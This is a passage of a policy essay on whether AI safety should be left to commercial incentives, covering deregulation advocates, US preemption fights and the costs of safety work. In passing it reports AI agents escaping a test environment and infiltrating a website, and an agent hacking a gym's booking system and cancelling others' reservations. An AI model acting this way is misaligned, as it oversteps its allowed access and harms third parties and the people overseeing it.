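# Should AI safety be left to commercial incentives?

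## What does it mean to leave AI safety to commercial incentives?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It includes research into how the systems behave, testing before release, monitoring after it, and safeguards that stop systems from helping with dangerous requests. The companies that build the systems currently decide mostly for themselves how much of this work to do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that grew out of a 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, found that 12 companies published or updated risk-management plans for their most capable models in 2025. It also found that most risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have started to write some of the practices into law.

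In the second half of 2026, people argued loudly in public about whether commercial incentives are enough. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that hundreds of its AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) had broken out of a test environment and infiltrated a website, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, later called for AI development to slow down. Opponents of a slowdown answered that companies already have good reason to make their products safe, because unsafe products lose customers and attract lawsuits.

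The view that AI safety should be left to commercial incentives has mild and extreme versions. In the extreme version, safety work is worth doing only where it is profitable, regulation and unprofitable safety work are costs to cut, and even people who worry about AI should want them cut.

### The terms of the argument

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write code, answer medical questions and carry out tasks online. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and Meta is one of their competitors. There are few such companies, partly because, according to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

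A commercial incentive is a reason to act that comes from expected profit. Companies can increase their profits through sales, but also by building a good reputation and avoiding accidents and lawsuits. The incentive to avoid lawsuits depends on the law, and people who want to leave AI safety to commercial incentives generally do not want to abolish the courts.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, but writers differ on which people. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) take alignment to mean that a system acts as its developer intends. Meta's published manifesto instead calls for an agent to share its user's goals. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* points out that some users value bullying and harassment. An agent fully aligned with such a user can harm other people.

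In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so the price does not reflect it. For example, a bar that plays loud music until three in the morning keeps the neighbours awake, but the price of its drinks does not reflect the disturbance. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make fake intimate images of a real person. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, none of which is included in the cost of developing the product.

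### Three claims that can come apart

The extreme version bundles three claims.

- A: Safety work that does not raise profit is overhead.
- B: Regulation does more harm than good, even to safety.
- C: People who care about AI safety should therefore oppose both regulation and unprofitable safety work.

Claim A could mean that spending that never makes or saves a company money is overhead in its accounts, which is true by definition. It could also mean, more interestingly, that the public loses nothing when the company cuts that spending. This second claim is false if some unprofitable safety work prevents harm to people whose losses never appear in the company's accounts.

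Claim B is about a balance of effects, which plausibly differs from rule to rule. A duty to report accidents, a licence requirement for training large models and an outright ban have different drawbacks, so evidence against the ban is only weak evidence against the reporting duty. Defending B as a general claim requires finding a fault that nearly all AI rules share. Possible faults are that legislators will always lag behind the technology, or that large companies will always shape the rules to suit themselves.

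C does not follow from A and B. If B is true, someone who wants fewer disasters has a reason to oppose regulation. But that person, unlike a shareholder, has no particular reason to object to work that lowers a company's margin, provided the work does some good. To persuade them, a defender of C must also argue that the unprofitable work achieves nothing or that it backfires, for example by slowing careful companies while careless ones catch up.

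### Who comes near them

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, comes close to A when he says that users will not want misaligned agents, and close to B when he rejects an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that market forces and competition will make models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, comes close to A when he describes alignment as "just giving customers what they want". He comes close to B when he suspects that frontier developers are pushing for regulation to achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (post reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*).

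Neither Zuckerberg nor Sacks takes the most extreme position. Zuckerberg wants a larger and more varied set of independent evaluators to test developers' models, and he points out that Meta held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks says companies are responsible for making their products safe. He has also told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frighten them. Their argument allows that unprofitable safety work can be worthwhile, but it requires that there be little of it, because the safety work that matters also helps sell the product. This claim is more generous than A and easier to test.

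Other writers reach B for the opposite reason, because they fear what AI might do. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes safety staff who spend months meeting outdated requirements while a more dangerous problem waits. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that one proposed regime for frontier models would give vast power to entrenched companies, and *Risk of AI deceleration* predicts that regulation will drive research into secrecy. These are predictions, and *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues through short invented stories, some of which are deliberately incompatible with each other. It also says that any honest debate must weigh the costs of regulation, which is a much weaker claim than opposing every rule.

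Nobody of note seems to defend C in full. Its halves do turn up, though in different hands and for reasons that have little to do with profit:

- *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the last term is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) doubts that technical safety research helps, and then asks for more lobbying and policy work, which is the reverse of B.
- *What just happened?* complains from inside the field that no widely shared definition of "alignment research" makes it robustly good for the world. The complaint concerns the research's effects, and the remedy on offer is better norms and accountability.
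- Matthew Barnett, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, set out in April 2024 a list of ideas that leave him less inclined to support heavy AI regulation. He gets there by being more optimistic about AI than most of his peers.

C is therefore best treated as the limiting case of the debate, the position someone would reach by taking A and B as far as they go. Real opponents of regulation stop short of it, and where they stop shows a good deal about what they think the market leaves undone.

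### Weaker views that sound similar

Critics often take someone to be saying that AI safety should be left entirely to commercial incentives when that person has said something much more modest. The most common case is opposition to a single bill. A person can think that a bill covers the wrong companies, or requires too much paperwork from small developers, and still want a better bill next year. That person objects to how the bill is drafted and holds no view on whether safety should be left to commercial incentives.

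Preferring liability to licensing is a bigger disagreement, but it still leaves a role for the state. Under licensing, a company needs an agency's approval before it may train or release a model. Under product liability, it can release a model without approval but must by law pay for the harm a defective product causes. Sacks objects to an approval process that "supersedes product liability", in the words of a post quoted in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) likewise reports that he wants liability to discipline AI. Zuckerberg also counts the threat of liability among the forces that keep companies careful. Both men rely on judges and statutes to make companies pay for harm. They disagree with advocates of licensing about when the law should intervene and whether it should do so through an agency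 or a court.

Some people want one national rule. In the United States this usually means preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. A developer may want it because following dozens of different state rulebooks is expensive, and may be quite willing to accept a strict federal rule in exchange. Some supporters of a national rule would settle for floor preemption, a federal minimum that lets stricter state laws stand. Their position is close to B only when they ask Congress to override the state laws and propose nothing to replace them. Because the word "preemption" doesn't specify a replacement, it is necessary to ask what the speaker would put in place of the state laws.

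### What pays for safety work

Claim A divides safety work into the part that raises profit and the part that does not. The division depends on which work companies have a reason to fund. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. For each line of research, they asked whether it would make the product more useful, improve the company's reputation or help it comply with regulation. Research that scores poorly on all three is left to governments, universities and philanthropists.

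Companies fund a great deal of safety research because it improves their products. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also turned out to make chatbots respond sensibly to requests, whereas a model without this training would simply carry on predicting text. Work on better ways of using human feedback accounts for 39 per cent of the papers, by far the largest share.

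Concern for their reputation leads companies to fund safety work whose absence would embarrass them. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, an alter ego called Sydney emerged and threatened users. Research that keeps a chatbot steady in unusual conversations prevents such bad publicity, and it may also attract talented staff who prefer to work at a careful company.

Legal duties make companies pay for safety work that their customers would not have asked for. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications and the law entitles rejected applicants to an explanation. Somebody then has to fund research into how the model reaches its decisions. This source of money links claim A to claim B. Compliance work pays for itself only while the rule stands. If legislators repeal the rule, the same work becomes overhead, even though it still prevents as much harm as before.

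Public and charitable money has to cover the safety research that commercial incentives don't. For example, if everyone in a town had an agent that books restaurants, the agents could start bidding against one another, and no single developer would be responsible for that problem. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the safety of many AI systems interacting. They expected slow progress without outside funding in this area, in attempts to build systems that are safe by design, and in experiments that deliberately create small deceptive models to study them. Their count leaves out unpublished work and stops in mid-2024, before consumer agents became popular. It may therefore be out of date, though their reasoning about incentives has held up better.

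These sources overlap. Safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities, satisfy regulators and reassure customers, so companies have reason to pay for them. But companies also have reason to make the tests easy to pass, so the evaluations they fund can be weak. Delaney and colleagues recommend public support for evaluations regardless of how much companies spend. Alignment research also matters for both commerce and safety, and *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends that institutions acting in the public interest specifically support the part that reduces accidents or misuse.

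Some safety work comes from conviction rather than from any of these sources. The three companies in the count were each founded partly to reduce large-scale AI risk. Anthropic wrote most of the papers on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, and Delaney and colleagues wonder whether its values explain this better than any incentive does. They still left values out of their analysis, partly because companies may become more profit-driven as more money is at stake.

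Research is also only part of the cost of safety, since a company must then apply the findings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. If this is right, much of the safety that the market fails to provide could be achieved with existing methods.

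### Who bears the harm

A company's commercial incentive to prevent a harm depends largely on who is harmed. The profit motive should work best when the victim is a customer, since someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot might stop paying for it or using it. But this works only if the customer notices the problem. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. Because a friendly tone is pleasant, users may well keep preferring a product that misleads them.

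Sometimes an AI system harms identifiable third parties. An Australian man asked his AI agent to sign him up for gym classes, and the agent did so by hacking the gym's reservation system and cancelling other people's bookings, according to 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500 Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence*. The people who lost their bookings were not the developer's customers in this transaction, so they could not punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. They could complain, and in a more serious case they could sue, so the risk of lawsuits can still give the developer a commercial incentive to prevent such harm.

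Harm to society at large is harder to attribute to anyone. Chatbots introduce small errors into what they write and tend to tell users what they want to hear. Across hundreds of millions of users, this may worsen the information that everyone relies on, including people who have never used a chatbot. A single event can also harm all of these groups. For example, a cyberattack that a frontier model made possible might ruin a customer, expose strangers' private records and shake public trust in online banking. The customer can switch to another company, and the strangers may be able to sue. But a company doesn't lose a particular sale or face a particular plaintiff over the loss of trust, or over other harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Bengio and colleagues' point that private companies have less incentive to invest in prevention therefore applies to these harms.

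## Who argues for less AI regulation, and what have they achieved?

Investors, trade associations, some frontier developers and, since January 2025, the United States government have argued for less AI regulation. They helped stop a bill in Utah, and their European counterparts won a long delay for part of the EU's AI law. By early December 2026 they had not achieved their main American aim, a federal law that overrides state AI laws.

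### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) says economic growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that lasting growth has to come from technology because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited. He regards AI as a general problem solver that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics. He concludes that slowing AI in any way will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

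Andreessen trusts what he calls market discipline, in which a seller whose customers stay away must improve or leave the market. He doubts that officials could discipline companies themselves, because he agrees with the economist Friedrich Hayek that the people closest to each sale have the necessary knowledge. He also lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. They include "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management", regulatory capture and monopoly. Another is the precautionary principle, roughly the view that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He blames this principle for the West's failure to build nuclear power stations on a large scale.

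The nuclear example is a serious one, because people who would have benefited from a power station that nobody built rarely know what they missed. Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of the value it produces. If that holds for AI, the public loses far more than the company does when a rule delays a useful product.

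But Andreessen considers only the deaths that delay would cause. He does not estimate how many people would die from delay or how many a faulty or misused system might kill. Market discipline also does little for people who are not buyers, such as the Australian gym members who lost their bookings.

### Vance in Paris

In February 2025 JD Vance, the new American vice-president, made a similar case at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the theme of a summit two years earlier (Vance 2025, *Remarks*). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He expected the winners to be the countries that built power plants and chip factories.

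Vance was also suspicious of companies that ask for rules. He said they are very often the companies that already lead the market, so politicians should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the market leader. His example of a rule that hurts small firms was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He said small firms must pay endless compliance costs or risk massive fines, and that some have blocked European users instead.

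Near the end, Vance added that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window, but focus matters". This puts safety below growth without dismissing it, which is milder than calling unprofitable safety work overhead. But he said little about which concerns he would keep. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and accepted that the internet should be safe for children, but proposed no safety duty for AI developers.

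More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). American business groups and free-market think tanks were pleased. Richards (2025), who works on technology policy at the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the think tank R Street, praised the speech for its commitment to "permissionless innovation", the principle that inventors should be free to try things without first asking an authority.

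### The campaign against state laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law for these groups to repeal, but state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). American opponents of AI regulation have therefore put most of their effort into federal preemption of state AI laws.

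Advocates of less regulation first tried a moratorium. A 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The margin probably overstates senators' support for state AI laws, since politicians often abandon a measure once it is clearly going to lose.

President Trump then tried to achieve part of the same goal without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered "onerous".

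A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the plan depended on winning in court and on how badly states wanted the money. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected separately. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

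The White House also intervened against a single bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed HB 286, which covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those earning at least $500 million a year had the heaviest duties. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Companies whose popular chatbots might attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

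On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) partly attributes the bill's failure to the administration. That is plausible, although many state bills fail without federal opposition.

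HB 286 mostly required companies to publish plans and report accidents, and it did not require a licence. If the White House thought even this was beyond repair, it probably objected to any state law on frontier safety, rather than to the details of this one. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June, by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. Voters may have had other reasons to choose him, but defying the White House over AI did not stop him from winning.

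In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, praised the framework for its emphasis on American leadership in AI. His association's economist had estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, a figure based on the association's own assumptions. The framework had no legal force, since only Congress could turn it into law.

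States kept legislating in the meantime. CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill in Connecticut, and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. California and New York have passed laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, that require the biggest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, as Ramzanali and Lenhart note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed federal freeze on their power to regulate AI.

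### Europe's delay

European advocates of lighter rules usually argue that regulation hurts competitiveness. In a 2024 report requested by the European Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued that the EU has fallen behind the United States in productivity largely because it has so few big technology companies, and that overlapping and inconsistent digital rules make it harder for young companies to grow. Draghi wanted simpler rules and much more investment, but he did not propose leaving safety to the market.

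The EU's AI Act places demanding duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Companies expected most of these duties to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July and moved the starting dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The package also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

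The delay saves companies money and gives them more time to lobby for weaker duties, but the duties are still law. They apply mainly to AI used in sensitive decisions and regulated products, while the Act has separate rules for companies that make general-purpose models. The delay is therefore weak evidence about how strictly Europe will treat frontier developers.

### What the administration did in June 2026

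While it was fighting state laws, the Trump administration also used its own powers over AI companies. In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That same month the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Governments normally use such controls to keep sensitive goods out of foreign hands. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart say the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

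This was a much stronger intervention than anything Utah had proposed. HB 286 would have made Anthropic publish a plan, whereas the Commerce Department stopped the company from offering a product. An opponent of regulation could defend treating the two differently, because a government that acts only when a particular model looks dangerous leaves all other models alone, while a permanent reporting duty burdens every large developer every year.

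When the government acts case by case, companies do not know in advance what will prompt it to intervene. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who cite them, want Congress to create a new regulator, so they have their own reasons to oppose case-by-case action. But a company that cares only about profit might also prefer a written rule, because it could at least plan a product launch around it.

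The administration's record on chips also fits poorly with one of the main arguments for preemption. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman from Indiana, warned that America could fall behind China by regulating itself "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Yet by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

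None of those chips had shipped by May. Nvidia has since said it halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. In November, the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Even so, anyone who thinks a duty to report accidents would endanger America's lead should explain why selling China hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would not.

Industry leaders also disagree with one another. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. On this evidence, Zuckerberg is closer to opposing AI regulation in general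 than several of his competitors are.

### From "no guardrails" to "joint guardrails"

In September 2026, around the time of Dario Amodei's call to slow down, Trump rejected guardrails for AI. Axios reported him saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But on 24 September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American and Chinese officials were discussing guardrails in private. Two days later, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries would create a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

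On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported. The promises resemble duties that several states and members of Congress want to impose by law. A law would still bind a company that decided these measures had become too expensive.

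In the midterm elections on 3 November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called the two a "crucial or major factor". Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

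These results are bad news for opponents of regulation, but they do not show that voters want strict rules for frontier models. The pollsters asked about AI and data centres together, so someone angry about a data centre's effect on their electricity bill could answer yes with no opinion on safety testing.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a more relevant question in an earlier survey. It found that 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). That is good evidence that most Americans do not want less regulation, although it does not show which rules they would choose.

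Trump had rejected guardrails in September, but his language changed after the elections. He met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced the next day that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him saying that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump said he was open to reasonable rules, but not to ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

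The guardrails are limited so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The understanding about military decisions also does not require any company to test a chatbot before releasing it.

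### The price of preemption

Congress has moved away from blocking state laws without replacing them. Since the Senate removed the moratorium, the leading proposals have added federal safety duties, and the most recent one would leave stricter state laws in force.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal duties it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, removed July 2025 | AI laws, for ten years | None on safety |
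| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Public safety frameworks and independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Plans for severe risks, incident reports and independent audits |
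| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less strict than the federal one | Wider incident reporting, plus disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, wrote the Great American AI Act as a bargain in which states would have kept their power to regulate how people use AI but lost control over how companies build it. The draft's main duties would have applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers' published frameworks would have had to address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

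Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. They apparently preferred one set of federal rules to the prospect of many sets of state rules, though the audits were easier for them to accept because only a handful of companies would face them. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, objected to the limits on state power. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI safety, said the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. The group had already paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

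The draft was then split into separate bills. Eleven cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Utah's HB 286.

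Section 9(b) of the Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would rule out most of what HB 286 contained, though states could still make rules to protect minors. Another provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This would give the department explicit authority and a stated test for the kind of intervention it improvised against Anthropic in June.

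On 19 November, about two weeks after the elections, Trahan released a summary of a new version that changes Section 9(b) to floor preemption, so Utah could still pass its own bill if that bill protected people better than the federal law. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

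Some developers that publicly support regulation still want a federal law that overrides state laws. Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have preempted state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. After the draft leaked, many people, including AI safety advocates, objected, and Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. Ramzanali and Lenhart say the draft went beyond what Anthropic had advocated in public.

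Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless both houses pass the FRONTIER Act by early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can still veto what they pass. A federal floor would also give trade associations less than they have asked for, because developers would still face much of the patchwork of state laws they wanted Congress to remove.

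## How much do safety work and regulation cost a developer?

Trade associations want one federal rulebook because complying with many state laws costs their members money. Claim A rests on a similar complaint, that safety work is overhead unless it raises profit. But people use "overhead" for at least four different costs, and some are much larger than others.

A developer has to pay testers and buy computing time for them. It also needs lawyers and compliance staff, whose cost depends little on the size of the company, so the burden is greatest for small firms. Safety training may make the model less capable, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax, and testing and paperwork may delay the launch. A weaker model or a late launch isn't recorded as an expense, but either could cost the developer far more than the testing.

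### The testing bill

In a late 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much American safety rules would add to the cost of training a model. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. On his reading, all three would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or help create biological weapons. The companies would have to tell the government if a model could do either.

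Alexander based his estimate on two nonprofits that already do such tests, METR and Apollo Research, which he guessed spend $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a developer to do similar work itself, because companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. If it cost $25 billion, testing would add 0.1 per cent to the training cost.

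Alexander's final estimate of 1 to 2 per cent is ten to twenty times his initial figure of 0.1 per cent. He had asked some people who work at AI companies whether the initial figure seemed right. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 per cent in total. He then added "maybe another 1%" for outside audits and a way to verify the location of chips, which he expected safety campaigners to ask for next. Most of the estimate therefore comes from an informal conversation with insiders and a guess about future laws.

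The percentage also depends on a very high training cost. For a model that costs $500 million to train, which is closer to the *International AI Safety Report*'s figure, the same $25 million of testing comes to 5 per cent, excluding any costs from complexity or delay.

Alexander was mainly answering the fear that safety rules would make America lose its lead over China. He put America's computing power at ten times China's, and calculated that a 2 per cent rise in training costs would reduce this to about 9.8 times. He also cited a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling advanced Nvidia chips to China would reduce it to about two times. Even if the rules cost ten times as much as he thinks, they would reduce the lead by less than the chip sales would.

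### Can a developer separate testing from everything else?

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but disputes how Alexander adds up the cost. Krishnan argues that the calculation works only if safety testing is strictly separable from the rest of development, and he thinks no organisation works like that. He says extra work creates "coordination friction", which slows everyone down.

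Suppose engineers find an improvement a week before launch. If the change makes the safety tests out of date, the company has to repeat the tests or give up the improvement, and the testing budget doesn't account for either.

Krishnan's own example is Facebook's legal department. He says it has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but puts far more than a 2.5 per cent strain on the business. The claim about strain is his impression rather than a measurement. He later explained that he had pieced together the 2,000 figure, which includes people who are not lawyers. He also accepts that the department probably prevents enough trouble to justify the slowdown.

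Alexander replied in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that friction is the same as the "complexity, personnel, and delay" that insiders had described to him. He had already multiplied the testing bill by ten to cover it, so adding more would count it twice. Krishnan accepted 1 to 2 per cent as an insider's view of the extra cost, but disagreed with treating friction as a tax, because he saw it as a limit on how fast a company can move.

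The difference between added expense and delay matters because delays can accumulate. A company that pays 1 per cent more for every training run has slightly less money for other things. If delays instead make each round of development take 10 per cent longer, the company finishes about nine rounds while an unregulated rival finishes ten, and it falls further behind every year.

Alexander is right about the double counting, at least for the delay to a single model. A percentage of training costs is a poor measure of lost speed, as Krishnan argues. But to show that safety rules slow developers greatly, he would need to compare how fast they worked before and after a rule took effect, which he doesn't do. He also notes that the major developers already spend heavily on evaluating and monitoring their models. A law that requires them to continue should burden them much less than one that makes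 them start from nothing.

### What a late launch costs

Delay can be expensive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer has revenue of $40 billion a year and a new model would raise it by 10 per cent, or $4 billion. Launching the model two weeks late would then cost about $154 million in revenue, roughly six times the $25 million testing bill.

In this example, Alexander's estimate of 1 per cent of a $25 billion training run comes to $250 million, which leaves $225 million after the testing bill. That would cover just under three weeks of delay, with nothing left for extra staff. If a safety rule delayed every major launch by two months, the delay alone would cost about $667 million, and Alexander's estimate would be much too low.

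The calculation probably overstates the loss from a short delay, because it counts lost revenue without subtracting what the developer saves by not running the new model for those two weeks. Some customers will also buy two weeks later. But if a large customer signs a year's contract with a rival in the meantime, the developer loses that business for much longer than the delay.

Some rules cause much more delay than others. A company can write most of the safety plan that SB 53 requires while its model is still training, and none of the duties listed in the California Legislature's analysis of the law requires the company to get official permission before launch. A licensing system would require that permission, and the cost of waiting would depend on how quickly the agency worked.

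Companies also delay launches when no law requires it, as Meta did when it held back Muse for several months. For the developer in the example, a three-month delay would cost $1 billion in revenue. The tests cost very little by comparison, so the developer's main decision is whether to act on the results.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is easier to measure than friction. Researchers can test a model, train it to be safer and then test it again.

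Early work looked at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's ratings that made chatbots commercially useful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Merging models worked best of the remedies they tried, though a slight loss remained. These results are now mostly of historical interest.

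Newer studies look at reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained the open reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tested its reasoning on two sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. They measured its safety by counting its harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

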